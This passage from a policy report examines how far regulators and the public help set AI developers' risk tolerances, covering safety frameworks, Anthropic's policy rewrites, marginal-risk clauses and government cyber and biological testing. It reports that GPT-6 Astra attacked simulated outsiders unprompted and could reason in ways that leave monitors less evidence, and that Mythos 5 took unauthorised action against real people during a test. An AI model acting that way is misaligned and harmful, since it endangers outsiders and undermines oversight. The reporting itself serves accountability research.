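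Amazon is harder to score. It promises to work with governments on threat models and thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues credit this promise only under risk modelling. Threat models belong there because they describe how a harm could happen. But every capability threshold implies a risk tolerance, so an official who helps Amazon choose a threshold would also influence its tolerance, even if nobody mentioned tolerance. The promise doesn't commit Amazon to asking what level of risk would be acceptable, so a strict scorer could still defend a score of 0%.

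Google DeepMind's 10% score is then difficult to justify. It is based on the company's statements that "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums" inform its capability thresholds. Neither source involves the public or a regulator. Research can help a company estimate risk, and an industry forum mostly brings together companies with the same interest in releasing models. If these sources justify 10%, Amazon's promise should probably score at least as high.

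Correcting the scores would not change the study's main finding on consultation. Raising Amazon from 0% to 25% on this criterion would add only about 0.2 of a point to its total. If Google DeepMind also dropped to 0%, Amazon would be the only company to score above 0%, and its score would be for a promise to talk.

### Gaps between documents and practice

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and system cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models. The researchers narrowed the scope because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card may record something a company did once. They also thought that counting every publication favoured large companies that publish a lot.

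A company's safety framework may not show what the company does. A developer could discuss acceptable risk with officials every month, write nothing about it and score 0%. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test several companies' models before release, and the two sides have probably discussed how much risk is too much. Even so, the Seoul signatories promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and how outsiders take part. A signatory that consults in private without disclosing it has broken part of that promise, and people who might disagree with the advice have no chance to respond.

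Developers may also fail to do what their frameworks say. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to publishing evaluation results. High marks show only that a company has made a commitment. A company can score well for committing to capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

The researchers acknowledge that scoring takes judgement, and some of their judgements concern their own work. Campos and Papadatos, who co-wrote the study, also proposed the risk management framework behind its 65 criteria, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The study's text and tables also differ in places. For example, Meta scores 30% for risk analysis in one and 27% in the other. These are reasons to ignore small gaps in the ranking, but they matter less for a criterion on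 which nearly every company scored zero.

### What six companies left to outsiders in 2025

The table covers the safety frameworks of six large developers, in the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025. Developers revise these frameworks often, so the entries may not hold for later versions. "None described" means the researchers found no such process in the framework.

| Developer | Outside checks that safeguards are sufficient | Outside say on the risk tolerance | Commitment to stop if safeguards fall short |
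|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent security audits at the "High" level; optional checks of misuse safeguards | None described | Halts further development at the "Critical" level |
| Google DeepMind | None described | Draws on research and industry forums | Scored 25% or less |
| Meta | None described | None described | Stops development if mitigations fail, for threats that its model "uniquely" enables |
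| Microsoft | None described | None described | Scored 25% or less |
| Amazon | None described | Promises to work with governments on thresholds | Scored 25% or less |
| xAI | None described | None described | "May" temporarily shut a system down |

OpenAI reaches the second degree. If auditors find that its security is too weak, the company's own rules require it to act, but the auditors have no part in choosing those rules. The audit requirement covers only "High", the lower of the framework's two capability levels. OpenAI gives no detail on outside audits for the more dangerous "Critical" models.

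Amazon reaches the third degree if it keeps its promise, because governments would comment on thresholds, though Amazon could still ignore their comments. Google DeepMind names sources of information but gives no outside body a role. It also declines to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it considers its misalignment thresholds exploratory.

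Stelling and colleagues found no outside role at Meta, Microsoft or xAI in setting the tolerance or checking that safeguards are sufficient. The commitments these companies signed in Seoul entitle a government to be told more than the public only when the company considers that appropriate. In most of the twelve frameworks, the researchers found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. These frameworks presumably give no government the power to block a release, since such a power would have been easy to find.

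xAI's framework also shows how a company can change its tolerance with no outsider involved. An early draft contained specific capability thresholds, and xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had good reasons for dropping them, such as doubts about the tests. But a model that would have crossed the line in the draft no longer had a line to cross, and xAI had undertaken nothing that obliged it to ask anyone first.

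### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic changed its policy more than any other developer discussed here. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version the SaferAI researchers scored, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels", which it did not quantify. The commitment did not generally depend on what other companies did, but under one clause Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

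Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that commitment with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version discussed here, took effect on 8 July and keeps this structure.

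Anthropic says it made the change because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives a further reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. That problem arises wherever a company both judges whether it has reached a threshold and bears the consequences. Loosening the consequences reduces the problem, and so would having someone else make the judgment.

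Anthropic has published little about whom it consulted on the new version of its policy. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky led the work. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presents the changes as lessons from more than two years with the old policy. It mentions no regulator or public consultation in the changelog entry for the rewrite, though it may have taken advice privately.

Anthropic reports that, after its policy took effect, readers pointed out two unclear passages, which led to version 3.1 in April. One passage concerned AI that doubles "the rate of progress", which could have meant either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is probably harder to satisfy because doubling researchers' output need not double the speed at which models improve. The readers' comments led to a clearer threshold, but they were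 not invited to say whether it was set at the right level.

### Who decides under Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Staff experts write it, colleagues criticise it, and the company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors.

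Each report also has to explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks. Anthropic decides here how much risk is acceptable, and the policy sets no numerical limit. For known chemical and biological weapons, the recommended standard is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly" more likely to cause catastrophic harm. In the invented example from the first section, a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The two executives would have to judge whether that increase is significant.

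Under Anthropic's policy, governments receive information and advice but have no part in setting the thresholds, so their involvement is of the first degree. For new kinds of biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, recommend ways of detecting them early, and share this work with policymakers.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive a nearly complete report, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their comments, normally within 30 days. The policy directs them to assess the quality of the evidence and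 reasoning. They may also dispute any key claim, including the claim that the benefits justify the risks, so a bold reviewer could challenge how much risk Anthropic accepts.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published one such review on 5 November 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low. It disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

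Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026), quotes the declaration from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The timing doesn't establish that METR's review prompted the declaration. Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The threshold also concerns misuse, because Anthropic thinks faster AI research could bring on the biological and other dangers very quickly.

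Whether external review is compulsory depends on how Anthropic interprets its own wording. Zinner reports that Anthropic does not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. External review becomes compulsory when a *model* crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could hold that the company has met it but no released model has. The requirement would then not yet apply to any released model. METR could publicly dispute that interpretation but could not overrule it.

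Anthropic also controls the wording of its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may learn of a new threshold only once it applies. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Two revisions changed the threshold for automated research, and one changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A two-week comment period would have fitted between any two of these versions, though a consultation as slow as the nuclear regulators' would not work.

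Anthropic's recommendations go much further than its practice. The company writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. This would be the fourth degree, in which outsiders have to agree. National regulation could provide this, with countries harmonising their standards, and until then auditors or standards bodies could do the job by voluntary agreement. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like that of employees. Its July policy does not mention this work. These evaluators can see far more than a reader of a Risk Report, but access alone would leave them at the second degree.

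### Marginal-risk clauses

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them. Stelling and colleagues found these marginal-risk clauses in the 2025 frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic reasoned that, in such a case, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In its framework, Meta similarly promises to stop only for threats that its model would "uniquely" enable, which excludes threats that someone else's model already makes possible.

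To see how a clause of this kind works, suppose that two developers, A and B, have equally capable models. Releasing just one of the models without safeguards would add 0.5 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack, while releasing it with safeguards would add 0.05 in 1,000. Both companies have adopted the stricter tolerance of 0.1 in 1,000, so each needs the safeguards.

B now breaks its rule and releases its model without them. Most of the attackers who would have used A's model can use B's instead. If A also drops its safeguards, the yearly chance rises only a little further, by 0.05 in 1,000, because a few attackers find A's model more convenient. A compares this increase with its limit and finds that it passes:

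- risk added by B alone: 0.5 in 1,000
- further risk added by A: 0.05 in 1,000
- total added risk: 0.55 in 1,000

The total is five and a half times the tolerance that both companies adopted. A's number has not changed, but its baseline now includes B's model. B can then make the same calculation with A's model in its baseline and conclude that it too adds only 0.05. Each company accepts responsibility for 0.05, and neither accepts responsibility for the remaining 0.45.

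There is still a serious case for the clause. If A were the only developer, its safeguards would prevent 0.45 in 1,000 of added risk. With B's unprotected model available, they can prevent at most 0.05 in 1,000, while A still pays for them and turns away legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. Under a tolerance that ignored this, A would bear nearly the full burden for about a ninth of the benefit. But the calculation holds only while B's model stays available and unprotected. If B restores its safeguards or withdraws the model, attackers move to A's unprotected model, which alone then adds 0.5 in 1,000. A careful clause would require A to restore its safeguards at once, which A cannot do if it has published the model's files.

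The developer also has to know how dangerous its competitor's model is and how well the competitor's safeguards work. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company under pressure to release has an incentive to judge its competitors' safeguards weak. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. A government institute that had tested both models would be better placed to make the comparison.

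Anthropic's 2026 policy makes its commitments depend on competitors' conduct, which was previously grounds for an exception. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development if necessary for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their own safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but has not promised to.

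The new policy also sets conditions on using the argument from marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This gives the Trust something close to a veto (the fourth degree), but the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance and does not represent a government or the people exposed to the risk.

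A marginal-risk clause can also undo the effect of outside advice. Suppose A had consulted the public and a regulator before it adopted the limit of 0.1 in 1,000. Participants would probably have thought they were limiting the danger from an attack, but B's decision would have raised that danger to more than five times the limit without anyone asking them again. To prevent this, a consultation would have to cover the baseline as well as the limit. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. Under the same rule, A would have to mention the 0.5 in 1,000 as well as its own 0.05.

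## Government testing of AI models for cyber and biological misuse

Government testers have begun to publish the model comparisons that a marginal-risk clause depends on. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on its cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives a developer some idea of how soon its own safeguards may stop making much difference, because people can run a downloaded model without safeguards.

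UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created CAISSI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*) and changed the name again, to CAISSI, in autumn 2026. Both bodies test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024 they published results from joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

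### The GPT-6 Astra test, from agreement to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and both the company and UK AISI published findings from the government's tests. The tests were voluntary, so OpenAI could choose whether to hand over a model and on what terms.

OpenAI gave UK AISI access to Astra before release, with its cyber classifiers switched off. Classifiers are separate programs that block harmful requests and answers. Switching them off lets a tester see what the model itself will do, but the results don't describe the product that customers use. UK AISI could also read Astra's raw reasoning, the notes that the model writes while working on a problem, but it had limited time and could not finish one planned set of tests. OpenAI chose the launch date, so in effect it also decided how long the testing could last.

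UK AISI chose what to test and built a new evaluation based on recent cases in which AI models had carried out supply-chain attacks, slipping harmful code into software that other people use. Its researchers gave Astra a very hard hacking exercise in a simulation where the internet seemed to be accessible by accident, to see whether the model would leave the exercise and attack outsiders. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. The test measured what Astra does without being asked. OpenAI treats such behavior as a second route to serious cyber harm, alongside deliberate misuse by a person.

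#### 1 September: OpenAI rates the model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the higher of the company's two capability levels for cybersecurity. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system without help. Irregular, a private security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the higher rating, and it does not say that any government body took part in that decision.

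The framework that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 called for a halt to further development at this level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but gave no figure for the remaining risk.

#### 3 September: OpenAI releases it

OpenAI began the rollout two days later, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work than on ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

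The card also contains UK AISI's findings, so OpenAI had them before release. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked the user for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply. In a separate test, the institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

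UK AISI also warned that Astra might be harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning. The institute estimated that, without writing anything down, Astra could solve half of maths problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about how its written reasoning should look in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with these abilities could leave less evidence for monitors. UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it made no claim about how well OpenAI could monitor the model overall.

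OpenAI published these warnings, along with similar results of its own, and went ahead. It promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are safe. That limit is a kind of risk tolerance, but OpenAI has not said what it is. As a result, only OpenAI will know when models reach it, although UK AISI can measure how quickly they are approaching it.

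#### 28 September: UK AISI publishes its own account

UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and it published its post 25 days later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The 29.2% is well above the 12% that OpenAI had published, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

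The comparison between models matters more than the difference between the two percentages. One of OpenAI's main claims at launch was that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning it kept more closely to what users and developers wanted. In one of the company's tests, Sol attacked a decoy target in 55% of runs and Astra never did. In UK AISI's test, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results can be right, because the situations were different and a more capable model may complete attacks that a weaker one would start but fail to finish. But on 3 September the public saw only OpenAI's comparison.

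UK AISI thought the main weakness of its test was that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation would be less dangerous than these figures suggest. In earlier incidents, however, models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting in ways they should not have. The institute concluded that Astra might behave the same way outside a simulation, and that preventing harm might take monitoring and secure isolation as well as OpenAI's standard safeguards.

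#### Whether UK AISI took a position on release

OpenAI's system card includes no recommendation from UK AISI for or against release, and Help Net Security's report on the September post mentions none. The institute may have given a view privately, but OpenAI did not need its agreement. This was the second degree of involvement, in which outsiders supply or check evidence.

A testing body has good reasons to stay out of release decisions. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that expects the body to oppose a release could stop sharing its models. Scientists who measure how often a model misbehaves also have no special authority to decide how much misbehaviour society should accept. Someone else must therefore set that limit. When UK AISI found that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, no public body had set a maximum acceptable rate, so OpenAI had to judge for itself whether the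 result mattered.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

UK AISI's other main cyber tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. The institute builds simulated company networks and gives a model a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to compromise. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and, in a later evaluation, 6 of 10. The institute described this network as "small" and "weakly defended", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

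Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that completes 3 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, with 95% confidence. For 6 of 10, the range is about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap a good deal, so a rise from 3 to 6 is by itself weak evidence of improvement.

Small differences in reliability also matter more in a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of attacks, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can try again, but it could still go from rarely finishing an attack to usually finishing it without becoming much better at any one step. A developer that sets a capability threshold on completed attacks may therefore get little warning before a model crosses it.

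UK AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. The institute spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI published the results on 1 December.

| Simulated network | Model | Attacks completed | Median cost of a success |
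|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first result | 3 of 10 | Not given here |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later result | 6 of 10 | Not given here |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. A result of 12 successes out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

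#### Limits of the Zero Energy result

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats about the test, which made the attack easier in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and one standard protection did not work in the simulation. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than the researchers intended. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use.

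Other limits could instead make the results understate what models can do. UK AISI regards its figures as a minimum because it thinks better supporting software, a larger computing budget or a human guiding the model could all produce stronger results. In separate work, it found that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power the tester allows.

#### What the results say about acceptable risk

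A completed attack in a simulation gives a regulator evidence for one part of a risk estimate. Someone still has to estimate how many criminals would try, how many would get into a network, how often defenders would catch them, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker gets a foothold in 1 target out of 20 and that defenders stop nine intrusions in ten. If the model completes 30% of the attacks that remain, the overall chance of success is:

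0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.15%

If the model completes 60%, the chance doubles to 0.3%. If defenders also stop only half of the intrusions, it rises fivefold to 1.5%. UK AISI's tests did not measure the share of intrusions that defenders would stop, because the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack.

Cost also matters because it affects how many attempts people can make. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could make 1,000 attempts for $168,000 and, with a 0.3% chance of success each time, could expect about three successes. A success rate that looks reassuringly low for any single company may still mean a serious risk for a whole economy.

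None of these calculations determines what level of risk a government should accept, or how much the model's help to defenders should count in its favour.

#### How the British government used the result

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review the design of Zero Energy. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he urged companies to reassess their defences, disconnect systems that don't need the internet and fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. The NCSC also advised them to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

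By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider cyber access. The government addressed its public advice to possible victims, who had to pay for protection against a risk OpenAI had already decided to accept. Better defences are worth having whoever releases the next model, but the organisations paying for them had no say in Astra's release.

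#### Risks from the tests themselves

Government testing can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI in summer 2026, AI agents (models that can carry out a series of actions by themselves) took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". It later traced the incident to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had pursued a supply-chain attack. On 1 October, AISI reported on changes to make its testing systems more secure.

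Any organisation that runs dangerous tests has to decide how much risk the tests may impose on outsiders. The people whom Mythos 5 targeted had not agreed to that risk, just as a reactor's neighbours have not agreed to the risk of an accident. A government could make a modest start on stating its risk tolerances by publishing a limit for its own tests, since it controls them and doesn't need a developer's consent.

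### What governments know about biological threats

In biology, private groups can do much of the testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, examined Astra before release. It found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. OpenAI also used questions from SecureBio and other outside scientists in its own tests.

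Governments can add information that AI developers don't have. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are seeking biological weapons, how skilled they are and where past attempts failed. This information helps evaluators estimate how many attempts to expect and how likely one is to succeed without AI. Officials who know about past weapons programmes can also recognise when a model's answer solves a problem that held back one of those programmes. A company's biologists might consider the same answer harmless, or worry about an answer that would help nobody.

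#### Who contributes what

In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of UK AISI's tests of AI models. Models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

The institute also studies safeguards. In October 2026 it reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The method worked, but further training could sometimes undo its effect. Another study examined whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological tools from published papers. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than it seems to. Findings like these can change an estimate of residual risk even when the main model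 has not changed.

CAISI's 2025 mandate covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it puts the centre in charge of only unclassified evaluations. For classified ones, CAISI coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The Energy Department oversees the national laboratories, where scientists with security clearances can compare a model's answers with restricted knowledge of weapons. CAISI can therefore connect companies with experts they could not hire, while the laboratories do the classified work.

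The public has no good way to judge how much the national laboratories have contributed to any release decision. In the main part of the Astra system card, OpenAI names UK AISI and several private testers but not CAISI or a national laboratory. Officials may have tested the model without the government or OpenAI announcing it.

#### Sharing sensitive findings

A detailed report on what a model can do in biology may help an attacker. For this reason, OpenAI keeps its full attack scenarios private and shares them with selected outside experts. It publishes a summary of its safeguards report that leaves out details attackers could use.

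When a government official warns a developer that a certain kind of answer is dangerous, secrecy may prevent the official from explaining why. The developer then has to accept the warning on trust or ignore it. Employees with security clearances can help because they can see more of the evidence, but they may be unable to explain it to the colleagues who decide whether to release the model.

Most of this secrecy concerns the estimate of risk. A government could keep every pathogen, test question and intelligence report secret and still publish the highest chance it would accept of an attack in any year. In the example from the first section, people could debate a limit of 1 in 10,000 without knowing how the attack would work. They would have to trust officials who said that a model met the limit, but they would at least know what the limit was.

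### How far uplift trials can support a threshold

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, give one group access to AI and compare the results. This tests the risk of misuse more directly than giving the model an exam, because a model that can answer questions correctly may still be unable to guide a beginner through practical work.

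*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, is the best-known trial of this kind. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use AI models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

The groups' results differ by one person, so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices complete the whole set. But the numbers are too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, and a 7-point rise would roughly double the internet group's success rate.

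#### The number of participants needed

A developer testing whether its model raises the success rate by half, from 6.6% to 9.9%, would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. That is more than 14 times as many as in the trial. The hypothetical model in the first section raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and detecting that increase would take about 7,700 people in each group. Few organisations could train and supervise so many novices in a laboratory, and doing so would raise safety concerns.

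Researchers can get more information from fewer people by measuring progress on single tasks, where success is more common. They then need a risk model to work out what the results imply about a complete attack. For instance, help with an early stage matters more if a determined group could get past the later stages by hiring a specialist.

#### Participants and models

Volunteers in a supervised laboratory trial may give up sooner than terrorists would, and they work with harmless materials. Real attackers can take longer, work in groups and recruit people with training. Because some of these differences make the trial understate the danger and others make it overstate it, no single adjustment can correct for them.

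The models in the trial dated from mid-2025. Developers had replaced them by the time the results came out, and by the end of 2026 the strongest models were much better. A weak result for one generation of models doesn't show that the next will be safe. UK AISI's finding that AI helped non-experts in the laboratory does not directly contradict the trial, because helping someone with one task is different from helping them complete a whole series.

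#### What OpenAI does without a decisive trial

OpenAI treated Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It relied on four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, and Astra exceeded the warning level on three. On a virology test, Astra scored 56%, above the warning level of 31% and the expert average of 22%. On another test, Astra scored 63% and exceeded the warning level of 80% only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. This rule is cautious because a model that refuses may still know the answer.

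For the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design. For three of the tests, it surveyed 14 outside experts on where the warning levels should lie. It separately invited 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to a two-day workshop on threats and safeguards. Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests.

The survey comes close to the third degree of involvement, in which outsiders comment on thresholds. But the experts were judging what score would suggest a dangerous ability, not how much risk to accept. Fourteen specialists would be a small and unusual sample of the people who would bear that risk.

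Uplift trials can support a threshold in a more limited way. A clear increase in participants' success would be strong grounds for requiring safeguards, because it would show that the model helps real people. A finding of no difference should count for less unless the trial was large, used current models and gave participants plenty of time. As with any other risk criterion, the developer or regulator should decide and state how much uplift is too much before seeing the results.

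### CAISSI's capacity and independence

CAISI has far less money than UK AISI. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put CAISI's yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. That implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. CAISI is responsible for testing in the country where most of the leading developers are based, and its mandate also covers foreign models, security standards and international negotiations.

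CAISSI's leadership has changed repeatedly. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of its parent institute has also served as CAISSI's acting director. Without a permanent director, staff may find it harder to insist on early access to a model or to publish a result that a company dislikes.

The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress asked why. As recently as July, UK AISI had published an assessment of Kimi K3, conducted jointly with the American centre, which found that the model's cyber abilities were behind those of the leading closed American models. CAISI may still be testing models and passing the results to officials and developers. But if it doesn't publish reports, nobody else can check its methods or find out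 whether a company released a model despite a warning.

#### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays that report, says the officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said CAISSI's leaders were being brought closer to White House decisions because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

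In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and perhaps money. Both outcomes are plausible, and they could occur together. A testing body close to the president can get its results to decision-makers, who can also more easily discourage results they don't want.

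An elected government has a good claim to decide how much risk the country should take, because voters can remove it, but it has no comparable claim to decide what a test found. If the same office controls both the findings and the decision about how much risk to accept, the public can't tell whether officials found a model safe or found it dangerous and considered the benefits worth it. The British rule that kept HSE's commission out of individual licensing cases guarded against a similar problem in nuclear safety.

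The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent firms as a check on their companies' safety practices, but a company can limit such a firm's access or stop using it. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology non-profit Upturn, asked what role government testing would have if companies hire their own evaluators. Government testing would probably be most useful for work that private firms can't easily do, such as drawing on secret intelligence and comparing competitors' models under the same conditions. CAISSI would need enough staff to do that work and enough independence for people to believe the results.

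UK AISI is not independent of politicians. It is part of a government department, and the prime minister received the Zero Energy results before the public did. He then called for a clear line to keep AI under human control. But the institute published the results the next day and disclosed a setup error that had made its test easier, so outsiders could judge the evidence.

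## How the US executive branch influences AI releases

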